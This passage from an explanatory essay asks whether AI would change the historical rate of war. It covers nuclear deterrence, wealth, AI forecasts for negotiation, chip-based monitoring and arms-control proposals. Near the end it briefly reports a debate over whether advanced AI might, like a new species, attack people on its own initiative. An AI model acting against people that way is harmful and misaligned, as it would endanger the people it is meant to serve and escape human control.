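The routes are also unlikely to be independent. A fast change in the balance of power could tempt the stronger side, frighten the weaker one and leave both dependent on untested AI advice. AI could also weaken some of the protections the RAND researchers rely on, especially human oversight, if leaders feel they have no time for it.

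Their conclusion is most persuasive for wars between nuclear powers. Nuclear deterrence does little to prevent a war between two states without nuclear weapons, and such a war can still kill hundreds of thousands of people, as the war between Iran and Iraq did in the 1980s.

### Where the analogy could break

All these estimates assume that a period of advanced AI would resemble the past in important ways. Some differences could make the historical rate a large overestimate or underestimate of the risk.

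Nuclear weapons are the clearest reason to expect fewer great-power wars than the historical rate implies, since most of the wars in Clauset's data began before any state had them. They are also the main reason to fear that the next great-power war could be much deadlier than past ones. A single multiplier cannot represent both effects, so it is better to estimate the chance of war and its death toll separately.

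Many states are also much richer than those that fought the world wars. A rich government can support people who lose their jobs, and it has less need to seize land, because modern wealth depends more on skills and machinery than on territory. Poverty is one of the better predictors of civil war, so the risk of civil war might fall if AI raised incomes in poor countries. But the deadliest wars in the data were fought among some of the richest states of their time, and AI-driven growth would give governments more money for weapons.

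AI might help governments negotiate. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* points out that most writing on AI and war focuses on risks, such as "flash wars" that escalate too fast for people to stop, and that less of it covers how better information could help states bargain. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that rivals could each build AI systems to simulate crises, following common standards without sharing secrets. These systems might predict how a blockade would affect politics at home, or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. If their forecasts agreed, the rivals would be less likely to start a war through misunderstanding.

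Fearon gives a reason to doubt this in the same collection. Crises between great powers are rare and all different, so there are almost no past results to test a forecast against. Even a very capable AI's advice might be highly misleading, and leaders would struggle to tell. Shared forecasts would also not help solve a commitment problem.

Monitoring could help with that if it made promises easier to enforce. Brundage notes that chips can carry out only a limited number of calculations per second. Inspectors who knew where the advanced chips were could therefore check how a state had used most of its computing power and try to reduce the unexplained remainder to an acceptable level. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about traditional arms control, because civilian and military AI are often identical and inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic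 secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, for example by giving it distinct hardware.

Agreements like these may be valuable but unlikely. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter, but saw only a 15% chance that governments would set one up.

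The deepest difference between AI and earlier technologies may be that AI systems can act. Critics of Grilo's argument say that advanced AI would be more like a new intelligent species than a new tool, and compare its arrival to that of Europeans in the Americas. Native Americans could have learned nothing about what was coming from a record of peaceful inventions. Grilo replies that people design AI systems, which need not become as hostile as creatures that evolved by competing with each other.

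That dispute is mainly about whether AI would attack people on its own initiative, but AI systems could also change wars between people. Every war in Clauset's data needed people willing to start it and fight it. Historical rates of war can't show whether AI systems would be more or less willing than people to do so, because no past army used AI systems.
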